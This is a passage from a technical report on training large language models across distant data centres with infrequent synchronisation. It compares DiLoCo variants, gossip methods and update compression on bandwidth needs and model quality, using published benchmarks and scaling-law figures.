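In another test, Google trained a model of 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens with eight learners, four on each of two generations of its TPU chips. The paper lists the chips as TPU v5e and v5p in one place and v6e and v5p in another, and Douillard gives the second pair. The slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18%, and Google varied the speeds by another 10% to make the test harder.

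| Setting | Goodput | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 8 (wait for everyone) | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| K = 1, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| K = 1 with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With K = 8, the fast learners lose time waiting. With K = 1 and no grace window, no learner waits, but the synchroniser usually merges the work of only one learner at a time, and the model is much worse. The grace window gives other learners time to report, which recovers the lost quality without slowing any learner. The gap between 54.4 and 55.3 is probably noise, since scores in the paper's other small runs vary by about as much.

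This is good evidence that moderate differences in speed are manageable. But national clusters could differ by far more than 18%, and Google had already adjusted the number of chips per learner to suit each chip type's memory. A pooled run could similarly divide a large site into several learners, each about as fast as one of the smaller sites.

All the chips in Google's test came from one company and ran the same software. In principle, a run could use a much wider mix of chips and software, because the learners exchange only parameters and do not need to do their internal calculations in the same way.

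### Capacity that comes and goes

Some states might offer their chips only at night or between other projects. Google tested this kind of part-time availability by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens. Four learners were always available, and between one and twelve more joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle. Every run used the same total computation, so the extra learners could only shorten the run. Half of the computation took place while the extra learners were available.

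| Extra capacity while available | Decoupled DiLoCo, training time | Data parallelism, training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| +25% | 0.90× | 1.07× |
| +50% | 0.83× | 1.09× |
| +100% | 0.75× | 1.02× |
| +300% | 0.62× | 0.80× |

Under data parallelism, adding a few chips slowed training because all the chips had to wait while the new ones received the model, and every later exchange had to include distant machines. Decoupled DiLoCo benefited from even one additional learner, and benchmark scores did not clearly change.

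The times reported for Decoupled DiLoCo almost exactly match a simple calculation that assumes the extra chips join instantly and are never idle. For example, doubling capacity for half the work should cut the time to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the original. The reported times look calculated, so a real run would probably save somewhat less. The more useful result is that the model tolerated learners joining and leaving throughout training.

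In a second version of the test, Google fixed the number of steps and used the extra capacity to process more data. Loss on text not used in training fell by 0.17% with the least extra capacity and 1.30% with the most. Part-time clusters can therefore help a pooled run finish sooner or train a slightly better model.

Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on real hardware in four American regions. That run tested the effect of distance, but the cycle of part-time capacity was simulated. No published test combines very different chips, long distances and sites that go offline for hours, as a pooled run might.

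### Gossip instead of a synchroniser

Sites can also do without a central synchroniser by exchanging parameters with only a few others at a time, a method called *gossip*. Suppose four sites hold the values 0.80, 0.84, 0.96 and 1.00 for one parameter. The first two sites average their values and so do the last two, giving 0.82, 0.82, 0.98 and 0.98. If each site then averages with one from the other pair, all four reach the overall mean of 0.90.

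With random partners, the sites usually come closer together without agreeing fully. A standard formula gives the average share of the squared disagreement that remains after one round among M sites:

(M − 2) / (2 × (M − 1))

With eight sites, this is about 43%. A failed exchange leaves two sites' models further apart for a while but does not delay the other sites, whereas an all-reduce may have to restart if a single link fails.

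*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which Pluralis Research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, splits each synchronisation into two parts. After an outer step, each site starts the next round of inner steps from its own parameters while the sites average those parameters in the background. When the inner steps are done, the sites can also average their new outer gradients, but they have to stop training to do so. Each site then applies its outer gradient to the averaged parameters. Nothing is out of date, since every site has taken the same number of outer steps, but the sites start each round from slightly different parameters.

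Either part can involve all the sites or only random pairs. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens with eight workers, each a single A100 chip, and H = 100. They then simulated what share of the time the chips would spend computing if they were linked by home internet connections.

| Method | Background exchange | Blocking exchange | Perplexity | Time computing, 100 Mbps | Time computing, 200 Mbps |
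|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | None | All sites | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Gossip only | Pairs | Pairs | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| Mixed | All sites | Pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |
| Background only | All sites | None | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |

Less waiting makes the model slightly worse. The background-only version has the highest perplexity, but at 200 megabits per second it would process a trillion tokens in about 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo. Only the version that uses pairs for both exchanges avoids all-reduce completely, and a simulated 5% rate of link failures did not slow it down.

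That version performs worse with more workers. After 10 billion tokens, its perplexity was 0.7 points higher than DiLoCo's with eight workers, and more than 2 points higher with sixteen workers sharing the same total batch. A pooled run with five to ten sites would be nearer the eight-worker case. Its sites would also have much faster connections than homes do, so there would be less waiting time to save.

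Factored Gossip DiLoCo still gives every site the same number of inner steps. GASLoC, a gossip method from *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026), lets the number vary between sites. If two sites each take 4 seconds per step, but an exchange takes 20 seconds at one and 100 at the other, the first can take 30 steps and the second 10. Both then finish after 140 seconds. Cagnasso and colleagues report results close to DiLoCo's with 30 inner steps, and much faster training when some connections are slow.

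GASLoC gives every partner's contribution equal weight, regardless of how many steps went into it. It also assumes that all sites draw on the same pool of text, which would be false if each state kept its data within its borders. Even without a central machine, the sites still have to coordinate on the random pairings for each round.

Gossip can also make each exchange smaller. In *SPICE* (2026), sites send only some of their parameters. They send the values themselves rather than changes from an earlier copy, so a site doesn't need to keep a record of what each partner sent before. This suits a run in which partners change from round to round.

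Decoupled DiLoCo would probably suit a handful of large national clusters better than gossip. It has stronger evidence on mixed chips and interruptions, and its synchroniser needs little computing power. Gossip would be more attractive if the states could not agree on who should run a synchroniser, or if links between them failed often. No site would then hold the definitive model during the run, and the states would have to average the copies at the end.

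## How much bandwidth does a split run need?

A site's average sending rate depends on four numbers:

R = (N × b) / (H × t)

A site needs to send N × b / (H × t) bits per second, where N is the number of parameters in the model, b is the number of bits sent for each parameter, H is the number of inner steps between synchronisations, and t is the time per inner step in seconds. This is the size of one update, N × b, divided by the time until the next one is due, H × t. The site receives about as much as it sends, so it needs this rate in both directions.

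Take a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters and compress its updates to 4 bits per parameter. One update is then 4 × 10¹² bits, or 500 GB. With H = 100 and 10 seconds per step, a new update is due every 1,000 seconds, so

R = 4 × 10¹² / 1,000 = 4 × 10⁹ bits per second,

or 4 gigabits per second (Gbps). Ordinary data parallelism would send a gradient with 16 bits per parameter after every 10-second step, which takes 1.6 terabits per second (Tbps), or 1,600 Gbps. That is 400 times as much. A factor of 100 comes from the rarer exchanges and a factor of 4 from compression.

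Ten seconds is a plausible step time for a large national cluster training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips each have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, the machine would need 10 seconds to train a dense trillion-parameter model on 12 million tokens.

The step time depends on the size of the model too, so size largely cancels out. If a site performs F useful FLOP per second and processes B tokens per step, and the model has Nₐ active parameters, then t = 6 × Nₐ × B / F and

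R = (b × F) / (6 × H × B) × (N / Nₐ).

For a dense model, N / Nₐ is 1. A bigger model has larger updates, but on the same hardware its steps take longer by the same factor. This is probably why Douillard and colleagues found, in simulations of Streaming DiLoCo, that 1 to 5 Gbps was enough for models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. A faster site needs more bandwidth, unless it also uses larger batches.

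Mixture-of-experts models need much more bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3 has about 18 total parameters for every active one. With that ratio, JUPITER would finish the same 12 million tokens in 0.56 seconds, and R would rise from 4 to 72 Gbps. The organisers could lower R with larger batches or a longer interval, as far as training tolerates them.

### Bursts, rings and synchronisers

R is an average over the whole round, but in the original DiLoCo, a site sends its update in one burst and waits for the result. Sending 500 GB over a 25 Gbps link takes 160 seconds, so the chips would stand idle for that long after every 1,000 seconds of computation, or 14% of the time.

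Streaming DiLoCo avoids this by sending the model in fragments. If the site divides the model into 100 fragments and sends one per step, each takes 1.6 seconds, and the chips can keep training in the meantime. This works best if the fragments are about the same size. When each fragment consists of whole layers, there may be fewer fragments than steps, so the link is idle during some steps and overloaded in others. For *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google divided the layers into their component tables of parameters and, going from largest to smallest, put each table into whichever of the 24 fragments was smallest so far. This keeps the largest fragment at most a third larger than the best possible division would, and the model's benchmark scores were about the same as with whole layers.

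Averaging the updates adds to the traffic. A ring all-reduce among eight sites multiplies what each one sends by 1.75, so 4 Gbps becomes 7 Gbps. Compression complicates this because a sum of several 4-bit numbers usually doesn't fit into 4 bits. Streaming DiLoCo compresses what each site sends but adds the numbers at 32 bits. If each of the eight sites collected one eighth of everyone's update, summed it, and returned the result at 16 bits per parameter, each site would send 17.5 Gbps on average. To stay at 7 Gbps, the sites have to round the sums to 4 bits before returning them.

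A central synchroniser concentrates the load. Each of eight sites would still send 4 Gbps, but the synchroniser would receive 32 Gbps. Sending back new parameters at 16 bits each would take 128 Gbps. Google's synchroniser has one part for each learner, and a pooled run could place each part next to its learner. The full-size parameters would then stay within each site, and only the averaging between the parts would cross borders, at the same 7 Gbps as in a ring.

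When a site returns after a long outage, another site has to send it a copy of the parameters and AdamW averages, which is more data than it sends in a regular exchange. For a trillion-parameter model, the copy is 6 TB. Delivering it within one 1,000-second round, as Google's recovery rule would require, takes 48 Gbps. A 25 Gbps link would take 32 minutes.

Signal delay hardly matters at these intervals. A signal takes only 0.1 seconds to travel through 20,000 km of fibre, half the circumference of the Earth. An all-reduce among eight sites takes 14 rounds, so if every connection were that long, the delays would add up to 1.4 seconds, which is negligible beside a 1,000-second interval. With 100 fragments, every exchange has its own 1.4 seconds of delay, but this still fits easily into a 10-second step. The software does have to keep sending without waiting for acknowledgements, because at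 4 Gbps a site sends 100 MB before the first acknowledgement can come back from the other side of the world.

### Making the updates smaller

The 4 bits per parameter in the example come from *quantisation*, which stores each number less precisely. Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit format uses one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so every value is plus or minus a power of two. In the earlier one-parameter example, the two sites' outer gradients of 0.10 and 0.06 would round to 0.125 and 0.0625, giving a mean of about 0.094 instead of 0.08. Over many sites and rounds, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Google found that 4 bits did almost no harm but 2 bits badly damaged the model, so quantisation alone can't reduce bandwidth much further.

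*Sparsification* sends only some of the values, usually the largest (top-k) or a random selection. The site must also send each value's position. *SPICE*, the gossip method that sends parameters instead of changes, picks 128 of every 4,096 values, or about 3%. A position among 4,096 takes 12 bits, so a 4-bit value would take 16 bits with its position. That averages half a bit per parameter, an eighth of what 4-bit quantisation needs without sparsification. In tests with eight copies of a small model and artificially slow links, SPICE trained faster than the alternatives at every bandwidth.

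If a site sent 3% of its changes and threw away the rest, much of its work would be lost. *Error feedback* prevents this by storing whatever the site did not send and adding it to the next update. Suppose a site sends only changes of at least 0.10, and one parameter changes by 0.03 in every round. For three rounds the site sends nothing for this parameter. In the fourth, the stored total reaches 0.12 and the site sends it. Error feedback also corrects rounding. If a site sent 0.125 instead of 0.10, it subtracts the extra 0.025 from its next update. This takes extra memory, since the site has to store a remainder for every parameter.

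Several training methods combine these techniques. Epoch AI describes DeMo, an optimiser from the startup Nous Research, as sending large updates first and letting small ones accumulate until they matter. SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's long intervals with sparse outer gradients, and the company Covenant AI has used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model. DiLoCoX, which Qi and colleagues published in 2025, also adds gradient compression to DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that the INTELLECT-1 run could in theory have trained a model eight times as large over the same connections if it had used 4 bits per value instead of 8 and sent only a quarter of the values.

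*From $O(mn)$ to $O(r^2)$* (2026) lists low-rank approximation alongside quantisation and sparsification as a way to shrink updates. It replaces a large table of numbers with the product of two narrow ones. A 10,000 by 10,000 table has 100 million entries, while a 10,000 by 100 table and a 100 by 10,000 table have 2 million in total. The method works better when more of the update consists of a few patterns that repeat across the table.

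Compression can also help a state whose clusters are each too small or too poorly connected to hold a whole copy of the model. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), from Covenant AI and the Canadian institute Mila, describes a method in which such clusters share one copy through pipeline parallelism and compress the intermediate results they pass to one another. Well-connected sites hold full copies and don't need this compression. In tests on models with up to a billion parameters, this method produced a better model for the same traffic than compressing intermediate results everywhere.

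Sparse updates are awkward to average, however. Eight sites that each choose 3% of the parameters may choose mostly different ones, so the sum could cover up to about a quarter of the model, and the messages in a ring would grow at every hop. Each site could instead send its sparse update directly to all the others. In the trillion-parameter example, each would send 0.5 Gbps to each of seven partners, or 3.5 Gbps in total. A ring with plain 4-bit updates needs 7 Gbps, so the eightfold saving would shrink to twofold, and with sixteen sites it would disappear.

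### Google's figures

Google simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model with H = 24. The table gives the bandwidth, in Gbps, at which the chips spend 95% of their time computing.

| Data centres | Time per step | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
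| 8 | 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

In Google's announcement, Douillard highlights a 236-fold reduction in the bandwidth needed across eight data centres, from 198 to 0.84 Gbps. Compression accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of about 60 comes from exchanging data less often and overlapping each exchange with more of the computation.

The formula for R gives results similar to Google's. For 5 billion parameters at 4 bits, with H = 24 and 1-second steps, it gives 0.83 Gbps, or 1.46 Gbps with the ring factor for eight sites. Google's figure is lower, perhaps because its simulator allows two fragments to travel at once and gives each the full speed of the link. For data parallelism, the formula gives 140 Gbps with the ring factor. Google's figure is higher, probably because a site can only send a gradient after the backward pass has computed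 it, which leaves less than a full second for the exchange. An organiser could use the formula for a first estimate, which may be off by about a factor of two.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on real hardware in four regions of the United States, with one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. According to Douillard, the connections between regions provided 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing internet links between data centres can supply. Training steps took about as long as when all the learners were in one data centre, because each exchange finished within a single step and the chips never waited. Sending a 24th of this model, or 500 million parameters at 4 bits each, takes 0.4 to 1 second at these speeds, before the ring factor.

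Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The *Decoupled DiLoCo* paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since Google used the minimum bandwidth available and anyone planning a large data-parallel run would reserve more in advance. The comparison is therefore little evidence of what a company or a state could do with better links. The more important result is that the low-communication run kept up its speed on a few Gbps, though with a model about an eightieth the size of the one in the worked example.

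### Buying enough fibre instead

The alternative is to build links fast enough for ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI worked out the cost for its hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, with 23 sites on a 4,800 km ring and an update about every 5 seconds. It capped each exchange at 250 milliseconds so that communication would add no more than five days to a 100-day run, even if none of it overlapped with computation.

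At 16 bits for each of the model's 72 trillion parameters, the gradient is about 1.15 million gigabits. Epoch AI's ring sends data in both directions at once, so each link carries roughly one gradient each way per step. At 6 million Gbps (6 petabits per second), the transfer takes about 190 milliseconds, and signal delay around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. The transatlantic cable MAREA has a thirtieth of that capacity.

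The network would cost little compared with the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that burying a cable costs $53,000 per km, and the 120 pairs of fibre inside it add about $6,700. The ring would cost around $290 million, and switches at the sites would bring the total to $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion. The estimate leaves out permitting.

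A pooled run of more ordinary size might not require digging to lay new fibre. For the trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps, an exchange that takes 5% of the step time needs 32 Tbps. Epoch AI assumes that a single pair of fibres can carry 51 Tbps, as 64 channels of 800 Gbps each. Neighbouring states could perhaps lease one pair on an existing route and train in the ordinary way, without an outer optimiser or model copies that diverge. As a partial precedent, Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested synchronous training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

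With a mixture-of-experts model, distance becomes a problem again. If steps took 0.56 seconds, 5% of a step would be 28 milliseconds, and the signal delay around a 4,800 km ring would use 24 of those. More fibre cannot shorten that delay, so the sites would have to use larger batches or overlap more of the exchange with computation. Bandwidth is also harder to get across an ocean than over land. On the transatlantic cable MAREA, 32 Tbps would use 16% of the total capacity.

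### What research networks can carry

Most public computing centres exchange data over research networks, which connect universities and laboratories. In Europe, GÉANT links the national research networks. GÉANT (2026) reports that in January it finished replacing the equipment on its 30,000 km backbone, which now supports connections of 800 Gbps. Connections between continents vary much more. GÉANT's *GEANT Global Map August 2026* (2026) marks some at less than 1 Gbps and others at multiples of 400 Gbps. One of the faster links runs between Montreal and Amsterdam, which Canada's research network CANARIE and its partners upgraded to 400 Gbps.

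The fastest example so far is a demonstration for a conference in June 2026, in which several research networks connected Amsterdam, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki at 1.6 Tbps over existing fibre. The longest span was 1,150 km, and much of the technology was only just coming to market, according to *Terabittiverkot siirtyvät visiosta käytäntöön TNC26:ssa* (2026), a press release from CSC, Finland's national computing centre.

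The next table shows how long each kind of link takes to send one full update of the trillion-parameter model if the link carries no other traffic. The 4-bit update is due every 1,000 seconds and the 16-bit gradient every 10 seconds.

| Link | 4-bit update | 16-bit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 67 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 25 Gbps | 160 seconds | 640 seconds |
| 400 Gbps (Montreal–Amsterdam) | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
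| 800 Gbps (GÉANT's backbone) | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1.6 Tbps (Nordic demonstration) | 2.5 seconds | 10 seconds |

Low-communication training fits easily on all but the slowest of these links. A state with a 1 Gbps connection would need to send at most a quarter as much data, by using sparse updates or a longer interval between exchanges. Ordinary data parallelism does not fit on any of the links, because even at 1.6 Tbps each exchange takes as long as the training step itself, before accounting for the ring factor.

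Research networks also have other users. In February 2026, the Czech research network's link from Prague to GÉANT averaged 18 Gbps of incoming traffic and 16 Gbps of outgoing traffic, with peaks of 284 and 161 Gbps (CESNET, 2026). A pooled run that sent and received 7 Gbps would increase the average load by around 40%, but the peaks show that the link can carry far more. The 72 Gbps for a mixture-of-experts model would be about four times the present average and would last for months, so a centre would have to arrange it with the network's operator beforehand.

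Europe is already planning faster connections for its supercomputers. EuroHPC JU (2024), the European body that funds machines such as JUPITER, invited bids for a network with speeds on the order of terabits per second. GÉANT won the contract, which it values at up to €60 million over 48 months, including design, construction and operation (GÉANT, 2025). Vilnius University, whose computing centres will join the network, says the first increase in capacity is planned for 2026.

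A terabit connection would still be too slow for synchronous training of the trillion-parameter model, but it would let the partners compress less and synchronise more often. If eight sites exchanged uncompressed 16-bit updates every 10 steps instead of every 100, each would send 280 Gbps on average, including the ring factor. Whether the extra bandwidth is worthwhile depends on how much the longer intervals between updates harm the model.

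## What does infrequent synchronisation cost in model quality?

With two to eight sites, DiLoCo usually needs 1 to about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary data parallelism to reach the same loss. This overhead grows with the number of sites and the time between synchronisations, and shrinks as models get larger. The evidence comes from models far smaller than frontier models.

### Why copies that drift apart learn less

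In data parallelism, every step starts from a model that has learned from all the sites' data so far. With eight DiLoCo sites that synchronise every 30 inner steps (H = 30), each site's copy of the model starts its thirtieth step having learned nothing from the other seven sites since the last exchange. The sites therefore spend part of their computation learning the same things separately.

Averaging can also undo some of what the sites learned. Suppose a model is right whenever the product of two parameters is 1. One site reaches 2 and 0.5, and another reaches 0.5 and 2. Both are right, but averaging them gives 1.25 and 1.25, whose product is 1.56. If the sites had drifted less, one to 1.1 and 0.91 and the other to 0.91 and 1.1, the product after averaging would be 1.01. The error grows faster than the drift, so a longer interval between exchanges does more harm.

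Horoi and colleagues compare the drop in quality from infrequent synchronisation to a known problem in model merging, where the merged model gets worse as more models are combined and as they train separately for longer. In their tests, much of the damage came from a few directions that dominate the averaged update. Capping those directions at the average strength lowered the loss of a 178-million-parameter model from 2.950 to 2.894. Strengthening the weak directions without capping the dominant ones lowered it only to 2.931.

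Batch size also affects quality. If the sites share a fixed batch, each added site leaves the others with less data per step and noisier updates. Larger models lose less quality, as the original DiLoCo paper predicted, but the reason is less clear.

### What the scaling laws show

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the reduction in model quality changes with model size and the number of sites. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with H = 30, tuning the learning rates and batch size for each combination. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. The number of sites did not change the total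 data or compute.

The table gives the final loss with data parallelism and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it.

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 site | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
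| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not run |

The column for one site shows the benefit of the outer optimiser alone. Training across two sites gives worse results than data parallelism for the smallest models, but better results at 2.4 billion parameters. At 10 billion, two sites do as well as one, so splitting the run did not measurably reduce model quality.

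Charles and colleagues summarise DiLoCo's loss L with a formula for N parameters and M sites:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

In this formula, doubling the model's size lowers the loss by 6.6%, and doubling the number of sites raises it by 0.8%. The percentage penalty for adding sites is the same at every model size, although the table shows it shrinking as models grow. Another formula, in which the effect of model size depends on the number of sites, had about half the error on held-out results.

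Separate fits for each number of sites give a loss of about 18.129 × N^(−0.0953) for data parallelism and 19.762 × N^(−0.0992) for DiLoCo with four sites, where N is the number of parameters. The four-site curve starts higher but falls faster. By these fits, DiLoCo should reach a lower loss than data parallelism above about 2.5 billion parameters with two sites, 4 billion with four and 10 billion with eight.

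The prediction held for two sites but not for four. At 10 billion parameters, four sites should have been about 0.35% ahead but were 0.3% behind. Their gap hardly changed between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters. The two largest models may have needed their own tuning, or the gap may stop shrinking. Charles and colleagues report that their curves predict the larger models' loss to within a few percent, but the differences between the methods are smaller than that. Nobody has checked the predicted crossover for eight sites in this series.

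DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than data parallelism. For a model of 10 billion parameters, the fitted curves put the best total batch for four sites at between four and five times the best batch for data parallelism, so the run can process the same data in less than a quarter of the steps. The larger batch probably works because each site updates its own copy of the model using only its share of the batch, which is still about as large as the best batch for data parallelism. This would help a pooled run, which needs large batches to keep several big clusters busy.

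Charles and colleagues varied H, the number of steps between exchanges, from 1 to 300. Exchanging after every step gave the worst results. At longer intervals, loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models. Horoi and colleagues tested eight workers on a model with 178 million parameters, tuning the settings for each interval. DiLoCo's loss was 2.4% above data parallelism's at H = 30, 3.3% at H = 120 and 4.4% at H = 240. A pooled run with a slow connection could therefore cut its traffic eightfold by raising H from 30 to 240, which would increase loss by about 2%, and probably by less with a large model.

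Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use. When Charles and colleagues used up to 16 times as much data with one, two and four sites, the methods' relative performance changed little, even without retuning.

### From loss to compute

Even a 1% difference in loss is significant, because lowering the loss by that much takes about 23% more compute. This estimate comes from the data-parallel curve. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the curve implies that loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.048.

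By this conversion, using eight sites instead of data parallelism is like dividing compute by 2.2 at 35 million parameters, by 1.4 at 550 million and by 1.25 at 2.4 billion. For four sites at 10 billion parameters, the figure is 1.06.

Epoch AI uses the same study to estimate that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. The formula with both N and M gives a similar answer. Eight sites raise the loss by a factor of 8^0.0116 ≈ 1.024, or 2.4%. Offsetting this takes a model 1.28 times as large, and therefore 1.28² ≈ 1.6 times the compute.

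Epoch AI then extrapolates to 10,000 sites by assuming that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5:

penalty = 1.5^(log₈ M)

The base-8 logarithm of 10,000 is 4.43, and 1.5^4.43 is about 6. The next table applies this rule to other numbers of sites. The last column is the number of sites divided by the penalty, which shows how many sites' worth of compute remains.

| Equal sites | Compute penalty | Sites' worth of compute left |
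|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14× | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.3× | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.5× | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.5× | 41 |
| 1,000 | 3.8× | 260 |
| 10,000 | 6.0× | 1,660 |

Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it may be much too optimistic for large numbers of sites. When Horoi and colleagues increased the number of workers on a 178-million-parameter model, each doubling raised the loss by more than the one before. The loss was 2.4% higher than with data parallelism for eight workers, 6.8% higher for 32 and 16.5% higher for 128. By the conversion above, 16.5% corresponds to more than a factor of 20 in compute, whereas Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of 2.6 for 128 sites.

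The gap at 128 workers arose partly because they shared a fixed batch of 524,000 tokens, so each had only two passages of about 2,000 tokens per step. A run with thousands of participants would use larger batches and a larger model, and both should help. A better merging method also helps. IsoLoCo, a version of DiLoCo with Iso-C merging and momentum, reduced the gap to 9.7% at 128 workers and beat data parallelism with up to four.

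National clusters avoid most of this problem because there are few of them. Each counts as one site however many chips it has, because the chips can share one copy of the model. Under Epoch AI's rule, ten machines the size of JUPITER would have a penalty of about 1.6. But if the organisers divide a large cluster into several learners to save time, each learner counts as a site, and the time saved has to outweigh the loss in quality.

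### Benchmark scores at equal compute

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares the asynchronous method with data parallelism on larger amounts of data, using the same compute for both. These runs used eight learners and no simulated failures. Scores are averages over seven text and seven image benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, data parallelism | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
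|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

In the announcement, Douillard gives overall averages of 64.1 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 for data parallelism. He does not say which model they describe, but they are close to the numbers for the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

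Models trained with infrequent synchronisation score about the same on text as their data-parallel counterparts in every comparison. The image results are less clear. The 5-billion-parameter model trained on 72 billion tokens did worse than its data-parallel counterpart on all seven image benchmarks, and the 9-billion-parameter model did worse on six of the seven. Neither of the long runs shows this deficit, so more training may remove it.

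Google also found similar scores for a mixture of experts with 3.8 billion active parameters, trained on 233 billion tokens. It was not obvious that infrequent synchronisation would work for these models. Training has to spread tokens evenly among the experts so that a few don't process most of them, but each learner can balance the load only over its own data.

Benchmark averages are too coarse to rule out a moderate compute penalty. Under data parallelism, training the 2-billion-parameter model on five times as much data raised its text score from 61.8 to 64.5. At that rate, a 25% difference in compute would change the score by about 0.4 points, and scores in Google's small runs vary by about a point for no clear reason. The results rule out serious damage, but they are compatible with the 1.25-fold compute penalty that Charles and colleagues' losses imply for eight sites at a similar model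 size.

### Does the damage appear later?

After the initial training on general text, developers train a model further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Two models with similar loss might respond differently to this further training. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* with nanochat, a small open-source program by Andrej Karpathy that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers, using H = 100 for initial training and H = 30 for the later stages.

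After initial training, the DiLoCo model was somewhat worse than the data-parallel model, scoring 0.179 against 0.207 on a combined benchmark called CORE. After the later stages, it was much worse, scoring 24.7% against 33.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%. When the researchers switched the DiLoCo model to data parallelism after the initial stage, it scored 24.5%, so returning to ordinary training did not repair it. Acker and colleagues suggest that the workers' internal representations drifted apart, and that averaging kept this from showing in the loss but later training could not fix it.

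A simpler explanation is that the initial DiLoCo training went badly. By the end of that stage, the model's loss was already 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the data-parallel model's. With eight sites and models of almost the same size, Charles and colleagues measured a gap of 0.045 and Horoi and colleagues one of 0.042. Both used H = 30, but the longer interval in Acker and colleagues' experiment should add only a few hundredths to the gap. Acker and colleagues took their settings from earlier work, and these may have suited nanochat badly. Their experiment shows that later training may not make up for a poor DiLoCo run, but it is weak evidence that a good run has hidden damage.

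Google tested this by giving its 5-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, the same further training.

| Initial training | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Multilingual (GMMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

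*Decoupled DiLoCo* concludes that the method does not harm later training, and attributes the nanochat result to a gap that existed before that training. The table mostly supports this, since no score collapsed. But both DiLoCo models lost about three points on MMLU-Pro, which the paper does not explain. The two models' mathematics scores differ by almost seven points, so their lead over data parallelism may be partly luck. The later training was also a light version of Google's usual procedure, and it is still unknown how DiLoCo models respond to the long reinforcement learning that frontier developers now use.

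### How far the tests are from frontier scale

The largest model in these matched comparisons is Charles and colleagues' 10-billion-parameter one, trained on 200 billion tokens with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Only the two-site version equalled data parallelism. Google's comparison at 5 billion parameters used the most compute, about 3 × 10²² FLOP for a trillion tokens. The model trained on the most tokens, 1.3 trillion, had 2 billion parameters. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, but the published results for that run cover only its speed.

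Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs over the internet. The biggest of those runs used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which puts Grok 4 at around 6 × 10²⁶, or 20,000 times the compute of Google's comparison. The gap between frontier models and Google's comparison has probably widened since, because Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold per year.

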